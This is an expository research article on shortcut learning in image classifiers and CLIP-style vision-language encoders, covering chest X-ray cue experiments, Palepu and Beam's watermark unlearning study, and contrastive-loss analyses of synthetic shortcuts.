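# Shortcuts in fine-tuned vision-language encoders: what happens when the cue is manipulated, and why further training may not remove it

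## Shortcuts, vision-language encoders and further training

A neural network that classifies images learns from examples which features go with which label, and it may come to depend on a feature that has nothing to do with the task. This is called shortcut learning, and it affects both networks that learn from labels alone and vision-language encoders, which learn image features by matching pictures to text. The best known vision-language encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Anyone who can change the irrelevant feature in an image can change the prediction, and further training on better images does not reliably fix the problem.

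Chest X-rays are the standard example of a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, to detect pneumonia. Their data were 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so a model that could tell the two hospitals apart could predict the diagnosis fairly well without any evidence from the lungs.

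How well a shortcut performs depends on the measure. Zech and colleagues used the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ignores everything else would therefore rank a random positive and negative correctly 73% of the time, tie them 25% of the time and rank them wrongly the remaining 2%. That gives an AUC of roughly 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

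The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within each hospital, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, which I find more telling.

 The pooled score exceeds both, and Zech and colleagues attribute the excess to the network's adjusting its predictions to each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

They then trained a second network to name the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of its evidence highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right, but the network did not need the token, because on average 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH image. Later papers simplify this result. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a pneumonia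 detector that recognised hospitals by marks such as the token, and Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, refer to watermarks. Zech and colleagues did not show that the pneumonia network itself used the token. The problem they found is also harder to fix than these accounts suggest, since painting over the token would probably have left many other traces of the hospital.

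Research on COVID-19 detectors gave direct evidence that a mark on an X-ray can change a model's diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) followed the method of several published detectors, taking positive images from scientific figures and websites and negative images from the NIH. Predictive performance fell by half on images from other hospitals. They also swapped the left/right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The swap lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 in the positive image (dividing the odds by about 280) and raised them by 13.85 in the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million). Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had so large an effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, so their sizes are only illustrative.

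### Cue, core feature, shortcut

A *shortcut* is a learned reliance on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. That feature is the *cue*, which may be a token, a watermark, a background, a written word, or a trigger that an attacker has planted in the training data. The shortcut is in the network, so it can remain after the cue is erased from the image. *Core features* belong to the task itself, such as the appearance of the lungs in a chest X-ray.

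Other writers use the terms differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, while Palepu and Beam use "shortcut feature" for the cue. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, complain that papers on the same problem also call it artifacts, bias and hidden stratification.

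A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why ordinary testing misses the problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer indicated shape, because it had learned to classify by position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solved the training set equally well, and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended answer.

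### How CLIP learns

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has two *encoders*, networks that turn an input into a vector. One takes images and the other takes text, and both produce vectors of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions.

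The measure of fit between an image and a caption is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. A batch of $N$ pairs yields $N^2$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs. Training raises those and lowers the rest. For the image side the loss, known as InfoNCE, is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}
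$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, so their dot product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity. $i$ runs over the images in the batch and $j$ over all the captions compared with image $i$. The positive temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption, and the logarithm is natural. The text-side loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ instead compares each caption with all the images, and CLIP minimises the average of the two losses, $(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}})/2$.

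Suppose a batch has two captions, and an image has similarity 0.3 with the right one and 0.1 with the wrong one. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it. At that starting value, the right caption gets a probability of about 0.95 and the image adds about 0.06 to the sum. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, for which uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.4.

The name InfoNCE comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), who showed in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* that minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, so a lower loss need not mean a better estimate of the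 information that images and captions share. Their corrected version gave more accurate estimates but did not improve performance on downstream tasks. Mutual information is not needed to see how the loss can favour shortcuts, because the loss rewards any image feature that helps to pick out the right caption, and the formula has no term that distinguishes a core feature from a cue.

### From encoder to classifier

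In *zero-shot classification* nobody trains a classifier at all. One writes a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the texts, and assigns the image to the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity with it:

$$
\hat{k}=\underset{k}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \cos\big(f(x),g(t_k)\big)
$$

where $x$ is the image, $t_k$ the text for class $k$, $f$ the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $\hat{k}$ the predicted class. By this method CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, on the ImageNet benchmark without any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) points out that the class vectors act as a linear *head*, the final layer that turns the encoder's vector into class scores. The text encoder supplies the weights of that layer.

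A *linear probe* keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its vectors. It measures what a linear rule can extract, which may be less than the vectors contain. When van den Oord and colleagues probed a speech encoder for speech sounds, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.5% when they added a hidden layer to the classifier. Freezing the encoder also does not rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 1,024 fixed features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs, and the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals did not improve.

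*Full fine-tuning* trains all the weights further, usually with a new head on top of the encoder. In principle, it can change both the features and how the head uses them, so it has the most scope of any form of further training to remove a shortcut.

### Tests with the cue absent, aligned and reversed

The clearest way to detect a shortcut is to test the same network on images without the cue, with a cue that agrees with the true label (the *aligned-cue test*), and with a cue that points to the wrong label (the *reversed-cue test*). Palepu and Beam stamped chest X-rays with watermarks linked to the labels, and made all three versions from the same set of images.

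A network that uses only core features should score about the same whether the cue is aligned, absent or reversed. One that has learned only the cue should score near 1 when it is aligned, near 0.5 when it is absent and near 0 when it is reversed. A network that has learned both, but follows the cue whenever one is present, can still score well on images without the cue, so a good score there does not prove that the shortcut is gone.

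Naturally occurring cues rarely allow the full set of tests. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues studied pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain that is visible on the X-ray. Their network reached an AUC of 0.85 when every positive image showed a drain and 0.77 when none did, so it did worse on patients without a drain, among whom an undiagnosed case is most likely. They could not run a reversed-cue test because none of their test images showed a drain without a pneumothorax. Patients with drains may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. Using a cue that the experimenter adds avoids this problem.

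Testing at a new hospital is a weaker substitute, because some cues are also present there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals outside the training data. An external test could therefore miss a shortcut that relies on either.

Palepu and Beam call their reversed-cue test "adversarial". The manipulation moves or reverses a visible cue and requires no access to the network. In much of machine learning, an adversarial example is instead an image with a tiny pixel perturbation that an attacker computes to change the output. "Adversarial" can also describe a training method. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), for example, trains a classifier to be invariant to the view from which the X-ray was taken.

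### Two kinds of clean data

The obvious remedy for a shortcut is more training on clean data. This can be *cue-free data*, in which the cue never appears, or *cue-balanced data*, in which the cue appears but is independent of the label and so carries no information about the right answer.

In 2018, Zech and colleagues built a cue-balanced set, though not under that name. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. A network trained with pneumonia rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH scored 0.899 on images from those two hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. A network trained with a rate of 5% at both scored 0.739 and 0.732. The balanced images still carried traces of their hospital, but those traces no longer predicted pneumonia, and the inflated internal score disappeared. It is less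 certain that the balanced network was also better in Indiana, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment also tested only whether balancing prevents a shortcut, because these networks had not learned the hospital shortcut beforehand.

Cue-free and cue-balanced images have different effects on a network that already has a shortcut. If the network relies on a watermark, for example, it gets some cue-balanced images wrong, and each error raises the loss. Cue-free images contain no watermark, so the reliance causes no errors there and the loss does not penalise it directly. Much of the argument over whether further training can remove a shortcut depends on this difference.

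*Unlearning by further training* means trying to remove a learned reliance by continuing to train on clean data of either kind. Palepu and Beam use "unlearn" in this sense. The term "machine unlearning" more often refers to deleting the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a patient withdraws consent, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Success at one does not imply success at the other. For example, removing one patient's X-rays from the pneumonia data would barely change the difference between the hospitals, which is the reason for the shortcut.

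## The chest X-ray experiment with label-linked watermarks

In a four-page paper at a 2022 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Palepu and Beam tested whether further training on X-rays without watermarks removes a watermark shortcut, and whether the outcome depends on how the network first learned. They taught the same shortcut to a supervised network and a CLIP encoder, trained both further on X-rays without watermarks, and measured how much a watermark could still change the predictions. The supervised network kept nearly all of its shortcut, while the CLIP encoder partly recovered.

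### The watermarks

The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from 227,835 examinations. Palepu and Beam used its labels for five findings: atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air), edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Each finding had its own symbol, shown in their slides as the letters A, C, N, E and P.

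Each training image was selected for stamping with probability 0.9. A selected image received the letters of all the patient's findings with probability 0.9, and otherwise the letters of all the findings the patient did not have. So 81% of images had correct marks, 9% had wrong ones and 10% had none. An X-ray that showed only cardiomegaly would usually carry a C, but it might carry A, N, E and P, or nothing.

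Under this rule, a letter appears on 81% of the X-rays with its finding and on 9% of those without it, so seeing the letter multiplies the odds of the finding by nine. Not seeing it divides the odds by almost five. A patient with none of the five findings gets no letters under correct stamping, so an image without letters suggests health. The letters can reveal more together than separately. If few patients have four findings at once, four letters on one image probably mean that the stamping was wrong and that the patient has only the fifth finding. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that these associations were likely stronger than those in a typical dataset.

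The test images were 234 X-rays from CheXpert, another public collection, with labels that three radiologists had agreed on. For each finding, Palepu and Beam made an aligned-cue test by stamping the finding's letter on every X-ray with the finding, and a reversed-cue test by stamping the letter on every X-ray without it. They also tested the unmarked originals.

### Training and further training

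Both networks used a ResNet-50 image encoder pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The supervised network had a head with five outputs and learned from the labels alone. The CLIP encoder learned by matching X-rays to shortened versions of their reports, usually the findings and impressions sections. Its text encoder was pretrained on radiology reports, and Palepu and Beam froze all but its last layer. They trained both networks for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and kept the version of each with the lowest validation loss. They also trained a control of each type on the same X-rays without watermarks.

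A CLIP encoder has no classification head at this stage, so Palepu and Beam used zero-shot classification. For each finding they took 50 reports on patients who had only that finding, averaged the reports' vectors, and scored every X-ray by its cosine similarity to the average.

Further training used 2,235 X-rays, a random 1% of CheXpert's training set, with another 447 for validation. None had watermarks. The supervised network continued training with its existing head. For CLIP, Palepu and Beam discarded the text encoder, put a new five-output head on the image encoder and trained that. Both models trained for 100 epochs at a tenth of the original learning rate. This amounts to 223,500 image presentations, slightly fewer than a single pass through MIMIC-CXR at one image per examination.

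### Results

The table gives the AUC before and after further training, averaged over the five findings. The "before" scores for CLIP are zero-shot.

| Network | Aligned cue | No cue | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained with watermarks | 1.000 → 0.992 | 0.872 → 0.814 | 0.001 → 0.012 |
| CLIP, trained with watermarks | 0.946 → 0.897 | 0.686 → 0.804 | 0.165 → 0.648 |
| Supervised control | 0.866 → 0.869 | 0.866 → 0.867 | 0.865 → 0.866 |
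| CLIP control | 0.765 → 0.807 | 0.749 → 0.812 | 0.737 → 0.819 |

Before further training, the supervised network ranked patients almost perfectly when the watermark letters matched the labels, but almost entirely backwards when they did not. On unmarked X-rays it scored 0.872, marginally better than the control trained without watermarks, so an ordinary test on clean images would not have revealed this problem.

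Further training barely weakened the shortcut. The reversed-cue AUC rose only from 0.001 to 0.012, and nearly all of that rise came from edema, which reached 0.060 while the other four findings stayed at or below 0.001. Performance on unmarked X-rays got worse, with nearly four-fifths of the decline coming from atelectasis, which fell from 0.867 to 0.638.

The CLIP encoder was hardly robust before further training. Its reversed-cue AUC of 0.165 was higher than the supervised network's 0.001, but the encoder still ranked about five in six pairs of patients the wrong way round. After further training, its reversed-cue AUC was 0.648, better than chance even when every letter was wrong. On unmarked X-rays, the encoder nearly matched its control.

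Palepu and Beam write that this network still fails "almost half of the time" on reversed cues, which overstates the average. Its average AUC of 0.648 means it misranks about 35% of pairs, compared with about 20% on unmarked X-rays. The phrase fits atelectasis best, with a reversed-cue AUC of 0.567, followed by pleural effusion (0.595), consolidation (0.659), cardiomegaly (0.701) and edema (0.719).

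The controls show that the letters hurt performance because training had linked them to the labels, not because they covered part of the lungs or made the images look unusual. Stamping changed the supervised control's mean AUC by at most 0.003. The zero-shot CLIP control was slightly more sensitive, with a gap of 0.028 between the aligned and reversed tests, compared with 0.781 for the CLIP encoder trained with watermarks.

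### The size of the effect relative to the core signal

AUC values bunch near 0 and 1, so differences between them are a poor measure of how strongly each network relied on the letters. The following calculation, which Palepu and Beam do not make, puts the effect of a letter on the same scale as the evidence from the rest of the X-ray.

Suppose that the scores of patients with a finding and of patients without it follow normal distributions with equal variance, and that a letter adds a constant amount to a score. Then

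$$
\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unmarked}}=\Phi(c),\qquad
\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{aligned}}=\Phi(c+s),\qquad
\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reversed}}=\Phi(c-s)
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $c$ is the gap between the two groups' mean scores on unmarked images (the core signal), and $s$ is the amount that the letter adds. Both $c$ and $s$ are in units of $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations of the scores. In the aligned test the letter raises the scores of patients with the finding and widens the gap. In the reversed test it raises the scores of the others and narrows or inverts the gap. Solving for the two quantities gives

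$$
c=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unmarked}}),\qquad
s=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{aligned}})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reversed}})\right]
$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, which converts an AUC into a normal quantile.

For the CLIP encoder after further training, the unmarked AUC of 0.804 gives a core signal of $c = 0.856$. The aligned and reversed AUCs convert to 1.265 and 0.380, so the response to a letter is $s = 0.442$, about half of the core signal. For the supervised network, $c = 0.893$, and the aligned and reversed AUCs convert to 2.409 and −2.257, so $s = 2.333$, about 2.6 times the core signal.

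The same calculation for CLIP before further training gives $c = 0.485$ and $s = 1.290$, a ratio of about 2.7. So the zero-shot CLIP encoder relied on the letters, relative to the core signal, about as much as the supervised network did after further training. During further training, CLIP's ratio fell because the effect of the letter shrank by about two-thirds and the core signal grew by about three-quarters.

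If a letter adds a constant amount, the average of the aligned and reversed quantiles should equal $c$. For CLIP after further training, the average is 0.822, close to the $c$ of 0.856. For the supervised network it is 0.076, far from 0.893, so the assumptions fail badly there. In that network, a letter may have largely displaced the evidence from the lungs instead of adding to it. The figure of 2.6 is therefore rough and probably too low. It also depends on edema, the only finding whose AUCs moved clearly away from 0 and 1. For cardiomegaly, where the AUCs round to 1.000 and 0.000, the ratio is at least 3.4.

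CLIP's ratios for individual findings also vary around its average after further training, from 0.36 for edema to 0.81 for pleural effusion. The letter did not outweigh the core signal for any finding, but it came fairly close for pleural effusion.

### Heatmaps that missed the shortcut

Palepu and Beam also used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among the pixels of the image. It fades the image in from black and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way:

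$$
\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha
$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in image $x$, with black as zero, $F$ is the network's output for one finding, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the full image). To reduce noise in the maps, Palepu and Beam averaged them over several slightly noisy copies of each X-ray. They then measured the cosine similarity between maps of the same X-ray with and without a letter, and between maps from the networks trained with and without watermarks.

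The supervised network's maps changed drastically when a letter appeared, and in the example Palepu and Beam show, almost all the weight fell on the letter. CLIP's maps looked much the same with or without a letter and were similar to those of its control. They conclude that the two CLIP networks were functionally similar and that CLIP pretraining had kept the encoder relatively robust.

The AUCs contradict this. Palepu and Beam made the maps before further training, when the reversed-cue AUC was 0.737 for the CLIP control and 0.165 for the encoder trained with watermarks. Networks that rank the same patients so differently are not functionally similar. Most of a zero-shot score may come from features that all chest X-rays share, while the ranking depends on small differences between scores. If so, a letter could reverse the ranking and leave most of the map unchanged. Whatever the reason,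 the stable maps did not reveal a shortcut that was clear from the reversed-cue test.

### Was CLIP pretraining the reason?

Palepu and Beam attribute CLIP's better result to natural-language supervision. They argue that matching images to reports, which describe much more than five yes-or-no labels do, weakens the association between a letter and a finding. The experiment cannot establish this, because the two networks also differed in other ways.

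The most important difference is that CLIP received a new head, trained only on X-rays without letters, while the supervised network kept a head that had learned from watermarked images. In their poster, Palepu and Beam describe the classifiers as identical architectures that differed only in training, but "training" here covers both the pretraining objective and the history of the head. The experiment lacks a supervised network with a new head for comparison, and a later section discusses the evidence on such resets. The data used to fit a head can affect accuracy. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, fitted new classifiers to frozen image features, including those of an open version of CLIP. When the texture they had added to each image pointed to the wrong class, average accuracy was 0.569 for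 classifiers fitted on data where texture was uninformative and 0.114 for those fitted on data where it predicted the label perfectly.

The new head also complicates the comparison between CLIP's two AUCs, because the rise from 0.165 to 0.648 coincides with a switch from zero-shot scores to a trained classifier. Some of the improvement may come from the new head giving less weight to features that are still in the encoder, and the AUCs alone cannot distinguish this from a change in the encoder.

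Palepu and Beam made two randomly altered copies of each X-ray, and the CLIP training loss favored matching the copies to each other as well as to the report. If both copies carried the same letters, representing the letters would also have helped the encoder match the copies. The image-matching term may also have encouraged other features that made the encoder more robust. Without a version that omits this term, the effect of the reports alone is unknown.

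The two networks also differed in how much they had left to learn. CLIP started further training with a new head and a poor zero-shot score on unmarked images. The supervised network already classified such images well, and since none of them carried a letter, nothing directly pushed it to change its response to one.

Palepu and Beam's claim that the supervised network was "unable to unlearn the shortcuts" is also stronger than their data support. They tried only one short run on cue-free images at a low learning rate, and did not test cue-balanced data, a longer run or a higher rate. In their slides, they more cautiously report that the network did not reach a loss comparable to its control's "in the same time". They measured that loss on unmarked validation images, so it reflects how well the network classified without the letters and is weak evidence of how it would respond to them.

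With 234 test images, an AUC of 0.648 for a single finding has a 95% margin of error of at least 0.07 in either direction, by a standard approximation, and more if positive cases are scarce. Averaging over five findings narrows the margin somewhat, though less than it would if each finding were tested on different patients. The difference between 0.012 and 0.648 is far too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 0.814 and 0.804 on unmarked X-rays is too small to be meaningful. A larger worry is that Palepu and Beam report only one training run of each type, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary with another random start or another 1% of CheXpert.

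Their explanation has some independent support from a theoretical model in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023). In that model, matching images to captions reduces reliance on a misleading cue when the captions describe how core features vary from image to image, but this advantage disappears when each caption contains only the label. Radiology reports fit the first case fairly well, since they describe details that a yes-or-no label omits. The theory makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it accounts for these results.

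A more direct way to study the role of language is to add it to an otherwise supervised network. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested two methods of doing this in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. The first pushed the similarities between image vectors towards the similarities between written descriptions of their classes. The second passed the image features through a frozen piece of a language model. They tested both on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with the first method and to 20.2% with the second. They also used celebrity photographs, where most women in the training data were blonde and most men were not. Accuracy for non-blonde women rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with the first method and to 53.8% with the second.

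These gains are larger than the reported spread between runs, so language guidance seems to weaken some shortcuts. But a network that misclassifies four in five waterbirds on land still depends heavily on the background. Gowda and colleagues did not use CLIP's method of training on image-text pairs, so their results are better evidence about the value of language in general than about that method.

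### Later evidence from medical CLIP models

No replication of the watermark experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. The original researchers moved on to improving zero-shot classification. *TIER* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) proposes doing this with a penalty that makes each word of a report correspond to only a few regions of the X-ray.

Other groups have since looked for naturally occurring shortcuts in medical CLIP models, mostly chest drains in patients with pneumothorax. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models by zero-shot classification. Five did better when the patients with pneumothorax had drains than when they did not, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and recall. The detailed results show no such drop without drains for the sixth, CXR-CLIP, although the abstract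 says that all six did worse. CXR-CLIP's AUC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was 0.45, below chance, so its result is not evidence of robustness.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze its image encoder and trained linear probes at 17 points along it. The last probe detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. They cite 0.940 and 0.770 for an earlier supervised network trained on the same NIH collection. MedCLIP's smaller gap is in the direction that Palepu and Beam would predict, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute it to language.

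Pedersen and colleagues also found that the probes' confidence rose sharply in the last few layers for X-rays with pneumothorax, and they interpret this as a sign of a localised cue such as a drain. But the rise occurred in patients with and without drains, so it could equally reflect the disease. Another problem is that the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from an automatic detector, and when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye, they found an unrecorded drain in three.

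Their conclusion that CLIP-based models are "not inherently robust" agrees with Palepu and Beam's results, in which a CLIP encoder learned a strong shortcut even though it was trained on the text of radiology reports instead of bare labels. But neither study of drains trained the encoders further on clean images, so the evidence for the partial recovery that Palepu and Beam observed still comes from a single CLIP encoder.

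## How a contrastive encoder learns a shortcut from images and captions

The letters in the chest X-ray experiment appeared on the images but not in the reports, and the CLIP encoder still learned to rely on them. A contrastive encoder can therefore learn a cue that the text never mentions, as long as the cue helps match images with captions. A cue can help because it appears in both the image and the caption, as a shop's name might. It can also help because it correlates with something the caption describes, as the letter C did with an enlarged heart. Experiments on these two kinds of cue have led to opposite claims, one that contrastive training makes encoders depend almost entirely on a cue and the other that it protects them from relying on cues.

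### How a cue changes the loss

A small batch is enough to show the effect of a shared cue on the InfoNCE loss. Take four image-caption pairs and a temperature of 0.1, and suppose that every image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with each of the other three. The loss for each image is

$$
-\ln\frac{e^{0.30/0.1}}{e^{0.30/0.1}+3e^{0.20/0.1}}=0.744
$$

and the model gives the right caption a probability of 0.475. Now print a different number on each image and add the same number to its caption. If the encoders learn to represent the numbers, and this lifts the matched similarity to 0.80 while the others stay at 0.20, the loss falls to about 0.007.

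Once the loss is this low, the encoders have little reason to learn anything else about the images. For a single image with loss $\ell$, similarity $s$ to its own caption and probability $p$ on that caption, the slope of the loss is

$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}
$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Without the numbers, $1-p$ is 0.525 and the slope is −5.2. With them, $1-p$ is 0.0074 and the slope is −0.074, about 70 times weaker. A content feature that would raise the similarity, such as the shape of a dog that the caption mentions, now gets about a seventieth of the push it had before. Common optimisers rescale gradients, so learning need not slow by exactly that factor. Content would still lower the loss, but there is hardly any loss left to lower.

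The size of the effect depends on how well the cue distinguishes the pairs. If all four pairs carry the same number, the cue raises every similarity by 0.50, the increase cancels out of the fraction, and the loss is 0.744 again. If two pairs share one number and the other two share another, each image has a similarity of 0.80 with its own caption, 0.70 with the other caption that has the same number, and 0.20 with the remaining two. The loss is then 0.317, and the slope falls only by about half, because the encoders still need content to separate pairs that share a number.

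A correlated cue can lower the loss in the same way. Suppose each of the four captions names a different animal, and each kind of animal has its own coloured patch in the training images. The image encoder can learn to map a patch to a vector that points towards the right caption, even though no caption mentions patches. If the captions only name the animal, the patch is enough to match each image to its caption. If they describe individual photographs and the batch contains several dogs, the patch only narrows the choice to the dog captions, and the encoder has to use the photograph's content to pick the right one.

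When content alone already gives matched pairs a similarity of 0.80, the encoders gain almost nothing from learning a cue such as a number or a patch. A cue should therefore do more harm to an encoder that has learned nothing yet than to one that already matches its training pairs well.

### Numbers added to images and captions

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, ran an experiment very close to the worked example. They overlaid six handwritten digits along the top of each image and added the same digits as text to the end of its captions. A photograph of a baseball player, for example, might carry 101992 in both places. They used images from Flickr30k (31,000 photographs) and MS-COCO (123,287), each with five captions. Using the InfoNCE loss, they fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model for five epochs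 and trained VSE++, a smaller image-caption model, from scratch for 30.

The test was retrieval, which means finding the right captions for an image and the right image for a caption. Recall at $k$ is the percentage of queries for which a correct answer ranks among the top $k$. Bleeker and colleagues added up recall at 1, 5 and 10 in both directions, so the maximum score is 600.

When every image had its own number, both models scored perfectly on test data that also had numbers. The table shows their scores on test data without numbers. The last two columns show the scores with remedies that Bleeker and colleagues applied during training with numbers.

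| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Latent target decoding | Implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned essentially nothing except the numbers. Its score of 3.4 on Flickr30k is at chance level, since a random ranking would score about 3.2 on the 1,000-image test set. CLIP kept much of its ability on Flickr30k but less on MS-COCO, where the rate at which it ranked a correct caption first fell from 63.8% to 13.6%. MS-COCO is about four times larger, so five epochs probably meant more updates towards the shortcut, which may partly explain the difference.

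CLIP did worse on unnumbered images after fine-tuning on numbered image-caption pairs than it had before. Bleeker and colleagues conclude that the model had suppressed its original features in favour of the numbers. The retrieval scores do not show whether the encoder had lost those features or gave them too little weight in its vectors.

When the numbers appeared only on the images or only in the captions, CLIP's scores did not drop, and VSE++'s dropped only slightly, mainly on MS-COCO with numbers in the captions. The harm therefore came mainly from the models using the numbers to match images with captions, rather than from the numbers covering part of the picture or cluttering the text.

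Bleeker and colleagues also varied how many different numbers were available, by drawing each number at random from a range set by a count of bits. With zero bits, every pair carried the same number, and CLIP's scores did not change. As they added bits, fewer pairs in a batch shared a number, and scores on unnumbered test data fell further. We would expect this from the worked example, since a number displaces content only to the extent that it separates the pairs.

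Bleeker and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect lost content. The captions of an image overlap, but each mentions things that the others leave out. They call an image vector *minimally sufficient* for a caption if it contains everything that the image and the caption have in common and as little else as possible. Such a vector lacks whatever only another caption mentions, so it cannot be ideal for all of them. The argument assumes that contrastive training produces minimally sufficient vectors, but they acknowledge that nothing in the loss explicitly requires this. In the experiment, VSE++ also lost the content that all five captions share, which this argument does not predict.

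### Two partial remedies

Latent target decoding adds a second task, in which the model must use the caption's vector to predict the vector that a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, gives the same caption. The caption encoder then cannot discard the content and keep only the number. The image encoder benefits indirectly, because it has to match a caption vector that contains more than a number.

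Implicit feature modification makes the matching task harder by subtracting a small amount from the similarity of each true pair and adding the same amount to the similarities of the mismatched pairs before computing the loss. In the worked example, an amount of 0.1 would lower the true pair's similarity from 0.80 to 0.70 and raise the mismatched pairs' from 0.20 to 0.30. That raises $1-p$ from 0.0074 to 0.052, so content gets about seven times as much push as it did with the numbers and no modification, but still only a tenth of what it had without the numbers. The method adds the loss from this harder task to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it, so the real gain would be smaller.

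Both methods helped CLIP, but much of the lost recall remained. Latent target decoding recovered about a quarter of the loss on each dataset. Implicit feature modification recovered about 55% on Flickr30k and 26% on MS-COCO, compared with unprotected models that Bleeker and colleagues trained separately. The gain from latent target decoding on Flickr30k is the least certain, because at 27 points it is only a little over twice the standard deviation across the three unprotected runs.

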